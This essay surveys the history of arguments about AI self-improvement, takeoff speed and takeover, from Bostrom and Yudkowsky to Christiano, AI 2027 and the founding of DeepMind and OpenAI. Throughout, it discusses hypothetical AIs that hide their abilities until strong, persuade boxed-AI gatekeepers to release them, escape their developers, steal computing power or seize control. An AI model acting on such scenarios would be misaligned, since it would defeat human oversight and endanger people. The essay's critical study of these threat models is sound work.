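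Bostrom argued that even a machine with a modest goal could have reason to keep acquiring resources. His example was a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded, and each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first inspection adds 0.9 of a percentage point to its confidence, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so if inspecting has no drawback for the machine, it always has a reason to inspect again and to acquire more equipment for doing so. But if each inspection has a drawback equivalent to losing 0.1 of a percentage point, the machine inspects once and stops. The argument therefore depends heavily on a condition Bostrom stated, that the agent gives up nothing it values by using extra resources.

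Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for expecting AI to take power from humanity needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Bostrom claimed that certain intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. It doesn't follow that an agent's reasons to pursue these goals outweigh its other reasons, or that they extend to overpowering everyone else. For example, a biologist and a historian both have a reason to want a larger research budget, but neither normally has a reason to take over the university.

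A defender can fairly reply that law, conscience and the poor odds of success hold the biologist back, and that a superhuman machine might have none of these restraints. But the conclusion then depends on the machine's situation as well as its goal. Bostrom's own conclusion is conditional in this way. A machine that calculates digits of pi would destroy people if it expected to get more digits that way than by cooperating with them.

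Attempts to state the thesis precisely have given it partial support. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires and keeping options open, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is at least some truth in calling power a convergent goal. The idea may still predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems meant to prove that AI agents will tend to seek power.

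### Why passing tests might prove little

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells a story in which a machine seems safe in testing but turns on people after its release. Early AI systems cause accidents, including a driverless truck crash and a military drone firing at civilians. Better systems have fewer accidents, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a seed AI in an isolated environment, and they release it after seeing it become more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent.

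Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for an AI's change from good behaviour to harmful behaviour as it becomes more capable. In the simplest version, the AI has had a harmful goal all along and behaves well only because it is weak. Another version needs no deception at the start. Suppose the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first its best method is good work. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which works better. The goal hasn't changed, but tests on the weaker AI would miss the problem because the harmful option did not yet exist.

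Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to a move in the philosophy of religion. Critics of theism argue that some suffering seems pointless and so probably is, which counts against the existence of a good and all-powerful God. "Sceptical theists" reply that people understand too little to judge what purposes God may have. Bostrom likewise argues that people can't conclude an AI is safe because it seems safe. Danaher thinks this can prove too much. If a machine could conceal its intelligence, one might already be doing so, and he offers IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson and Google's self-driving car as candidates. He thinks people could reject this idea as absurd, since engineers routinely infer that something is safe because it seems safe, and doing so has served them well. Or they could accept it and shut down AI research, which goes further than Bostrom did.

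Both responses assume that the deception is perfect, and the argument is much weaker if the deception is only good. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI has a harmful hidden goal, and that a harmless AI always passes its tests. If a harmful AI always passes too, a hundred passes leave the chance at 10 per cent. If it has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing each test, five passes in a row lower the chance to about 0.35 per cent. Gradual progress would produce machines that try to deceive people before they are good at it, and people could catch some of them. A machine that jumped past that stage would give no such warning. Better testing of weak machines would still not rule out the electrodes, because in that version there is nothing to catch until the machine is able to act.

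### The decisive lead

Bostrom expected the takeoff to last years at most, so he thought a single project would probably gain a lead that nobody could overcome. Its AI could then set up what he called a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

Thorstad mainly disputes the growth that this step requires. He thinks such an extraordinary forecast needs extraordinary evidence, and that most kinds of research provide evidence against it because good ideas get harder to find. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

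Computer chips are a more awkward case for Bostrom because his own argument drew on their history. He asked readers to suppose that AI doubled in ability every eighteen months, roughly in line with the history of hardware and software, while people put constant effort into improving it. Improvement would then get easier as the machines got better. But the effort behind chips was far from constant. Thorstad cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that companies kept up the pace only by adding huge amounts of labour and money. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than hardware capacity. If he is right, k in the earlier equations is below 1, which rules out a runaway.

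Some newer arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad thinks their proponents have more to prove. If they expect slow growth, they must explain how one AI could get ahead of all the others, and why people should act now rather than leave the problem to a richer and better-informed generation. They must also explain how an AI with only ordinary powers, such as hacking and money, could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Thorstad points out that even someone who used every nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fail.

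These objections apply more to predictions of catastrophe than to predictions of escape. An AI that runs without permission on computers its developer doesn't control has already escaped, even if it never gains a lead over anyone.

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author answer critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. This may be enough to defend the growth premise, but the premises about goals need their own defence.

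### The box, the stolen computers and the paperclips

Many people learned of the escape argument through stories. One began as a reply to the common suggestion that researchers keep an AI in a sealed computer and let it communicate only with its programmers. Yudkowsky usually answered that a superhuman AI would persuade someone to let it out. When people told him they could not be persuaded, he offered to play the AI and try.

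Yudkowsky describes the first two games on a 2002 web page. The players talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The "gatekeeper" could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and would receive a payment for holding out. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 in July, both let the AI out.

Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for future games. The person playing the AI could not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper had to release the AI deliberately, so a trick would not count. Neither player could reveal what they had said unless both agreed. He wanted secrecy so that nobody could read a transcript and claim that they would have held out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, with people offering thousands of dollars. He thought these players were curious rather than sincerely convinced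 that they could not lose. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) reports that he won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

Yudkowsky, playing an AI, persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games, which refutes the claim that nobody could be talked into it. The games don't show how often this would happen, because there were only five players and all of them had volunteered. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers also knew that they were talking to a man and that nothing dangerous would get out. One member of a mailing list called the exercise ridiculous and asked what it would prove if the person playing the AI lied. Yudkowsky replied, in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), that the gatekeeper had the final say on the rules and had to announce the release personally. This makes cheating less likely, but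 without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether his arguments would have worked on someone guarding a real machine.

In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky uses an AI that takes over badly defended computers to make a point about speed, which holds just as well if the AI rents the computers. The example is about escape only if the AI has a reason to take what nobody has given it, and that reason has to come from instrumental convergence.

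The paperclip maximiser is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, whatever happens to people. Bostrom used it to show that a highly intelligent machine could have a silly goal, and that a silly goal could be as dangerous as a hostile one. Danaher quotes Yudkowsky's version, in which the AI is indifferent to people but has another use for their atoms. The thought experiment shows what would follow if both premises about goals were true, so it isn't evidence for them.

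*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contains a similar story, in which an AI sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It turns the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process. Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic using this story against a particular one-paragraph definition of friendliness. He answered that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the AI has done something terrible, so people must have some complicated way of judging such things. He hoped to build an AI that fully understood that way of judging.

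### Getting the goal right first

If people can't confine a superhuman machine, can't trust its behaviour while it is weak and can't correct it once it is strong, they have to get its goals right before it becomes strong. *Creating Friendly AI* was a nearly book-length attempt to work out how. Yudkowsky ruled out every safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they would fail in the long run.

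Yudkowsky also wanted designers to plan for the worst case, for which his rule was "Get it right the first time". A careful forecaster of a toll bridge's income might assume half the expected traffic, but a careful engineer would assume ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. By the same reasoning, an AI designer should assume a takeoff in weeks or hours, an AI that could probably hide its bad intentions, and no chance to shut down a faulty first version.

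Yudkowsky thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he also gave the stakes as a reason to prepare for one. An AI that runs a city's traffic endangers a few million people, while one with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions. On a simple calculation, a 0.1 per cent chance of the second deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first. He didn't accept this arithmetic strictly, but he thought it was a valid consideration in choosing which cases to prepare for.

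Yudkowsky was nearly certain that programmers would make mistakes, so he aimed for an AI that would want to learn what friendliness is and could correct its makers' errors. He considered building such an AI harder and more important than deciding what it should do in any particular case. Programmers would not need to write a complete list of good and bad actions, and the first version could contain errors as long as all of them were recoverable.

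This plan did not rely on controlling the AI. Yudkowsky expected the first such AI to have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. He suggested that it might need no rule against accumulating power, because it would lack humans' evolved tendency to abuse power. Omohundro's argument seven years later greatly weakened that reassurance, since his chess robot gathers resources without any evolved instincts. It also made a flaw in the goal more serious, because the machine would protect the flaw along with the rest of the goal. But the need to succeed at the first attempt still depends on a fast takeoff. If takeoff lasts years and the early versions are weak, people can switch off a bad one and try again.

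### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out, but in 2019 he questioned whether anyone needed to build the kind of machine it described. His report *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, starts from how people develop AI, with many separate tools and many teams. Each tool can automate part of the work, such as writing code, designing chips or running tests. Together, the tools could make AI research very fast, and the results could improve the tools. Drexler therefore accepted that AI might speed up its own development, but he denied that this required a single agent that rewrites itself and pursues a lasting goal in the world.

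He described the alternative as a set of services. A translation service receives a text, uses limited time and computing power, returns the translation and stops. It can be superhuman at translation and have no reason to keep itself running, because its task ends with the translation. On this view, people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence, including help designing better AI, from systems to which the chess robot argument doesn't apply.

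Bostrom describes a machine that is told to make 32 paperclips and never stops, because it maximises the probability of success and treats resources as free. A service with a small task and a fixed budget does neither, so his example doesn't show that such a service would also never stop. Yudkowsky had dismissed proposals of this kind in 2008. He listed communities of AIs, boxes and "Just make an AI that does X" among the clever shortcuts people kept bringing him, and said that explaining the specific flaw in each would take too long.

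A more concrete difficulty is that Drexler showed that such services were possible, but not that people would build nothing else. He accepted that someone could still build an agent with long-term goals, perhaps using the services. A company that wants a project finished may prefer one system that works on it for weeks to a hundred services that someone has to coordinate. Each time a developer gives a system longer tasks, a larger budget or more memory between jobs, it becomes a little less like the translation service and more like the chess robot.

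## What did the rationalists change after deep learning?

In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured an AI that writes a better method for storing its memories, installs it and thinks better from then on. An AI can only do this if it understands its own parts. Labs now build AI by deep learning, in which programmers write a fairly short program that adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the network gives better answers. Everything the network learns is stored in these weights, but nobody can say what most of them do, and examining them one by one would not show how they work together.

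A commenter called luzr foresaw this problem under *Hard Takeoff*. luzr thought that a weaker AI might be the first tutor for a mind made of learned numbers, and that each improvement would make the mind more complicated, probably faster than it got better at understanding itself. Part of the argument was weak. luzr asked how many atoms it takes to simulate an atom, and other readers replied that you can understand something without simulating it perfectly. They said less about how an AI would make sense of its own learned numbers.

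One reader explained that the objection might not matter much because, for an AI, writing a better AI and improving itself are nearly the same thing, though giving a newly built AI the same goals may be harder. luzr had also noticed this difficulty, and remarked that the "parent" AI would face the same problem with its descendant that people face with the parent.

Labs that talk about RSI today mostly mean this second route. A network that can't usefully edit its own weights can still write training code, choose data, run experiments and train a replacement. The replacement can then do the same, but each round may include a training run that lasts weeks or months, whereas a program can edit its own code in seconds. The replacement also gets its goals from training, so the original network can't simply copy its own goals into it.

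### Did the argument ever need a seed AI?

By 2022, people at OpenAI and elsewhere were asking why MIRI had spent so much time on self-improvement, and whether this was a sign of poor reasoning about AI. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* answered them. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, outlined the article, and his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote it up.

They defend the argument as a response to the opponents of its day, who said that human-level AI was impossible, that it would never exceed people by much, or that it would naturally be good. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computer hardware to keep improving at its usual pace even after machines joined in the research. Hanson held that human power lies in culture, which no single mind could outstrip. Soares writes that the important conclusion against these views was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve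 until it left people far behind, and never "expect seed AI".

Soares does accept one big change, that people might "fumble their way" to a dangerous AI before it does much self-improvement. If the first such mind is complicated and messy enough, it might work out how to build lethal nanotechnology before how to improve itself. This argument incorporates luzr's point and leads to a more alarming conclusion.

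A reader replied that the article misrepresents the past, because the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. The reader quoted the Institute's website from about 2006, which asked for money to start work on a self-improving AI, and the 2011 debate with Hanson. In that debate, Yudkowsky jokingly called his employer the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions" and described a small team that takes some new insights down to its basement and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

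The Institute's website is better evidence of what the Institute intended than Soares's account. The website matches the Institute's tax filings, while Soares joined the field in 2013 or 2014 and says he wasn't there for the earlier period. He also grants that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning. In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well, so it was reasonable to think that researchers would have to understand intelligence first, and could then build a small, clean system that took over the work.

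Soares has a better case on the logic. An AI could outgrow people without being a seed AI, and Yudkowsky's 2008 posts already listed other sources of sudden gains, such as extra hardware. But Soares also calls the old argument "vindicated", and his main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero shows that centuries of accumulated human skill need not limit a machine, but it shows much less about research in general, because Go has exact rules and a program can easily play millions of games. AlphaZero also didn't redesign itself, and its success doesn't resolve Hanson's main doubt, which was whether one project could pull ahead alone.

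Deep learning also undermined the early plan for making the machine safe, though it didn't weaken the reasons for thinking the machine dangerous. The plan in *Creating Friendly AI* relied on programmers building the right wish into the mind, and nobody can do that to a mind they don't understand.

Soares concedes that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. At a conference in January 2015, he put the chance that it would lead all the way to human-level AI at 10 to 40 per cent. He credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, with better predictions.

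### The forecast for 2005 to 2020

The early writers gave dates for their predictions. According to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that archives AI predictions, Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that his Institute's seed AI would "go critical" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Going critical means reaching the point where self-improvement sustains itself. The site traces the forecast to *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky published that June.

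Yudkowsky's forecast failed, since no seed AI went critical by 2020. He was wrong about the route as well as the date, because no team had built the kind of program he had in mind. Without such a program, the failure doesn't test his account of what one would do once it went critical. It does count against his confidence, because he gave himself a fifteen-year window and still missed it.

One of Yudkowsky's earlier remarks has held up better. In 1998 a correspondent on the extropians' mailing list asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy improvements when nothing else that grows in a similar way had. Yudkowsky replied that he expected a long period of adding computers and fiddling with the code before the breakthrough. Adding computers became a large part of how AI progressed, although the programs that benefited were trained networks.

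### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

After Hanson, the main critic of the idea of a sudden takeoff was Paul Christiano, who did not dispute that AI would speed up AI research. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

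An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, and one that doubles in one year grows by 100 per cent. At recent rates the world economy takes about 25 years to double, which is a little under 3 per cent a year. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff, where "slow" describes how much warning people get, would still bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Christiano's basic argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. He therefore expected AI to transform the economy before anyone built an AI that could take over. He thought the history of technology mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

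Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so it could have missed easy improvements in those abilities. AI companies are trying to build useful machines, he argued, so they would find early any small change that made their product ten times better.

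Yudkowsky attacked this essay at length in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano, who wrote it, in a chat channel. They disagreed most clearly about the years before the transition (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everybody dies more or less at once. He thought regulators would keep useful AI out of most of the economy, so even a very capable system might barely affect output. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely shortens the wait for the vaccine when approval takes most of the time.

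He also thought that small differences in ability could cause large differences in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions has a reason to wait, because its operators might catch it, but one that can hide everything has a reason to act. The second AI might come only hours after the first, whose behaviour would have given no warning.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how steady progress can still surprise people. If an AI's intelligence triples every year, its rise from 5 to 15 on an IQ scale might lead to a minor paper, while its later rise from 66 to 200 transforms the world. The growth rate is the same in both years, but people could predict the jump only if they knew what to measure and which level mattered.

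Christiano expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and a large speed-up in programming well before the end. At some point, people and AI together would make progress in AI twice as fast as before. The speed might double again after another six months, then after three, and so on. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into a single year, just as they fit into four years in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. So Christiano also expected an intelligence explosion. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving AI about as fast as they were, and he expected investors to have put trillions of dollars into the industry by then. Yudkowsky said that his own view nearly ruled out such a world.

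Yudkowsky used his reactor comparison to answer the claim that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would precede a great one. In a reactor, the reaction dies out at 0.999 new neutrons per neutron and grows at 1.001, though the two numbers are almost the same. *Astral Codex Ten* doubted that the comparison works, since nothing in AI research obviously corresponds to the neutrons a reactor loses. An AI that does some of the research already helps, just as interns can do much of the work in a laboratory that still needs its professor. This seems to describe actual AI research better, since coding assistants have improved by stages and sped up some parts of the work long before they could do all of it.

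The rest of the dispute was hard to settle because both views predict steady progress until near the end. Yudkowsky and Christiano took three months to find a question they would bet on. They chose whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was only loosely connected to takeoff. Christiano was also less certain than his role in the debate suggests, giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Astral Codex Ten*.

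The debate showed that Yudkowsky had changed his picture of self-improvement, replacing the small team in the basement with a large lab and its trained networks. In one of his examples from 2021, an AI helps with a dozen experiments inside DeepMind. Its developers use it to design a better version of itself, then give that version ten times the computing power. It realises that it should hide its abilities, and builds a secret copy elsewhere on the internet that steals more hardware. Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat this story as the foundation of his view.

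### *AI 2027*

Later writers tried to quantify the loop. A report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive work, by economic value, to AI that can automate all of it. The estimates used "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms.

*AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025, tells the same kind of story month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander of *Astral Codex Ten* and two others. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI agents to write its code and then to do its research. Each generation helps produce the next, until the human staff can barely follow the work. One generation has goals nobody intended and starts designing its successor to serve them. The story then splits into one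 ending in which the company slows down and regains control, and another in which it races on and AI kills nearly everyone by 2030.

AI 2027 keeps the closed loop of self-improvement from 2008, the leader whose advantage grows, and the AI that behaves well while it is weak. It drops the small program that understands itself. It also concedes a lot to Hanson's side. In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any person, yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before. Programming was only one part of the work, and the other parts now slow progress, much as they did for Engelbart.

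*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two milestones from Kokotajlo's team that show how the loop is supposed to work. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over AI research but need not be good at anything else. It then helps to build the second, an AI that outdoes the top experts in all white-collar work. In this account, AI research is the self-amplifying ability that Chalmers's version of the argument requires.

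In *AI 2027*, getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, far longer than the hours or weeks suggested in 2008 but much less than the decades some critics expected. The slower pace also lets people check the forecast along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the year of takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

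Kokotajlo's median date for superintelligence was 2027 when he published the scenario. According to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, he later moved it to 2029, partly because a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that coding assistants might be slowing experienced programmers down. By November 2026 he again expected superintelligence in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20 per cent.

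Kokotajlo's dates have moved by two years in each direction, so any one of them is a weak guide. But he changed them in response to measurements, which anyone can compare with what he wrote. The forecast Yudkowsky made in 2001 gave readers little to check until the period it covered had ended.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they want an international agreement to stop the work.

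The early plans did not account for deep learning, which is now central to the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights but not the mind that results, so they can train for good behaviour without knowing what the AI has come to want. Their main comparison is with human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like sweet food and invented sweeteners with no calories.

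They keep both premises about goals from the older writing, along with the belief that people will get only one real try. They rely much less on self-improvement. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and does enormous damage while still some way short of superintelligence. It puts off building a smarter successor because it can't be sure that the successor would share its goals. This is the dilemma that luzr mentioned in passing in 2008. The story also illustrates what Soares had called the big update, an AI that becomes dangerous before it has improved itself much.

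Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on self-improvement in their book, so they need another reason to think that people will get only one try. They argue that what engineers learn from AIs too weak to overpower humanity may fail on one that could, and then nobody would be left to correct the mistake. This argument is harder to make if progress is gradual, as Christiano expects, because people who work for years with AIs only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones can learn from many failures they survive. The reply is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower people. This reply is weaker if AIs start to deceive people before they are good at it.

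### Twelve months

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. In an interview that Patel published on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the risk significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions, and gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year unless they slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

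If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence built in a race would have a more than 30 per cent chance of taking over within the year. Christiano did not derive the figures from a published model, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates from someone who knows the field well.

His main short-term worry, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that AI is automating more and more of its own development, a feedback loop that rapidly increases the amount and quality of labour going into it. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario in which a swarm of a company's internal agents gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

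*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. He thinks better security would take at least a few months, and possibly 6 to 12. Without it, a lab that slowed down for safety could lose its models or methods to a rival that would not. He admitted that few people share this view. Asked what had changed his mind, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to a finding by METR about Anthropic. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had evidence of this kind in 2008. It concerns what AI can do, however, and Christiano still needs an argument about AI's goals to show that it might take over.

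Mowshowitz thinks that Christiano would have described much the same world ten years earlier, apart from the dates. But the dates affect the test Christiano proposed in 2018, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years, so if superintelligence arrived within twelve months and the economy then doubled in a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

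## How did these ideas reach the AI labs?

Christiano's career, from debating Yudkowsky to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, connects the rationalists to the labs, but it does not prove that the labs' ideas came from the rationalists. Two people can talk for years without either persuading the other, and an investor can back a company without sharing its founders' beliefs. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could also have found the idea of an intelligence explosion in Good's paper or a novel, or reached it through their own work.

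People, money and texts all leave records. The best records date from before each company existed, when nobody yet had a reason to reshape its history. Founders' later accounts of their motives are weaker evidence, although only the founders can say what motivated them.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had known people connected to the Singularity Institute for years. According to *Shane Legg* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he once worked at Ben Goertzel's startup WebMind, and the two popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Timelines lists Goertzel as the Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010.

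Legg defended his doctoral thesis in Switzerland in June 2008. The university's announcement, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), describes a study of AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent that Legg's adviser, Marcus Hutter, had devised. Roughly, AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has seen, gives more weight to shorter ones, and picks the actions that promise the most reward. It would need infinite computing power, so Legg asked how closely a real program could approach it. He proved that no simple prediction program can be extremely powerful. Complex programs that powerful exist, but nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them. Legg waited until the thesis's speculative ending to discuss whether people might soon build highly intelligent machines.

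Legg's thesis won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's speaker biography, *Shane Legg*. The prize shows that people close to the Institute had noticed Legg, but not that they had influenced him, since the thesis builds on Hutter's mathematics and was finished before it won the prize.

*2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a 2009 blog post in which Legg gave his impression that the Institute considered AGI so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He thought that relying on this one plan "spells almost certain failure". He proposed an organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, funding several promising teams and dropping any that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team made substantial progress, and then concentrate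 on making that team's design as safe as possible.

So before he founded DeepMind, Legg knew the Institute's position and shared its concern about safety, but he rejected its plan. In October 2023 he told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind. He also said that trying to contain a very capable system probably wouldn't work, and that developers would have to make it ethical from the start. Yudkowsky had argued much the same in 2001, but by 2023 many other people had too, so the resemblance doesn't show where Legg got the idea. Legg also proposed a different remedy, in which the system would reason step by step about the consequences of each option while people kept checking its reasoning.

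The evidence about money is stronger. The Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Legg spoke there in August 2010 about an automatic test for something like intelligence, and an attendee's note, *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), calls it the most interesting talk. The fullest account of what followed is Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, according to the retelling in *Book Review* on the Millicosm newsletter.

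Thiel had been giving money to the Institute since the winter of 2005–06, when he matched $100,000 in donations from others, and he had joined its board of advisers that February. Hassabis made his pitch at a party in Thiel's home, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on a *New York Times* report. He talked about chess and how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

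Yudkowsky therefore made an introduction, but his ideas may not have been why Thiel invested. Another review of Mallaby's book, *Book review* on GreaterWrong, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because DeepMind was so contrarian. By late 2012 he wouldn't put in more money because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who expected DeepMind to decide humanity's future would have had little reason to stop investing because other people were starting to agree.

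LessWrong readers have sometimes overstated this connection. One wrote that Thiel and Jaan Tallinn had funded DeepMind. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also donated to the Institute, replied in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he took no part in the first funding round. His fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis did think that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre. That was close to the central effort Legg had criticised in 2009. Mallaby calls this a "singleton" scenario, using Bostrom's word, but compares it to the Manhattan Project and to the space station where Ender Wiggin, the boy hero of a science-fiction novel, trains to save humanity. Mallaby,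 a historian, knew the word by 2026, but his use of it is not evidence that Hassabis had read Bostrom in 2010.

### OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. *Superintelligence FAQ* says that the price was $400 million and that DeepMind made Google promise to set up an ethics board. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had also tried to buy the company that year.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. In August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, published a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. In the second part, he thanked Luke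 Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, among others, for reading drafts.

Musk, Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015. Altman's posts are older than the company, so they can't be an explanation of its founding made up afterward. They are the best evidence that one of these texts reached a lab's founder before the lab existed. But Musk's concern about AI can't have begun with Bostrom's book, because he was trying to buy DeepMind, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity, months before the book appeared.

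Musk had other motives too. At a party, Google's co-founder Larry Page told him that worrying about AI replacing humanity was "speciesist", and Musk took this badly. DeepMind later invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In Mallaby's account, as *Book review* quotes it, they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to double-cross Hassabis. Musk feared superintelligence, but he also distrusted Google and had lost DeepMind to it. The record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

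Altman wrote in a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

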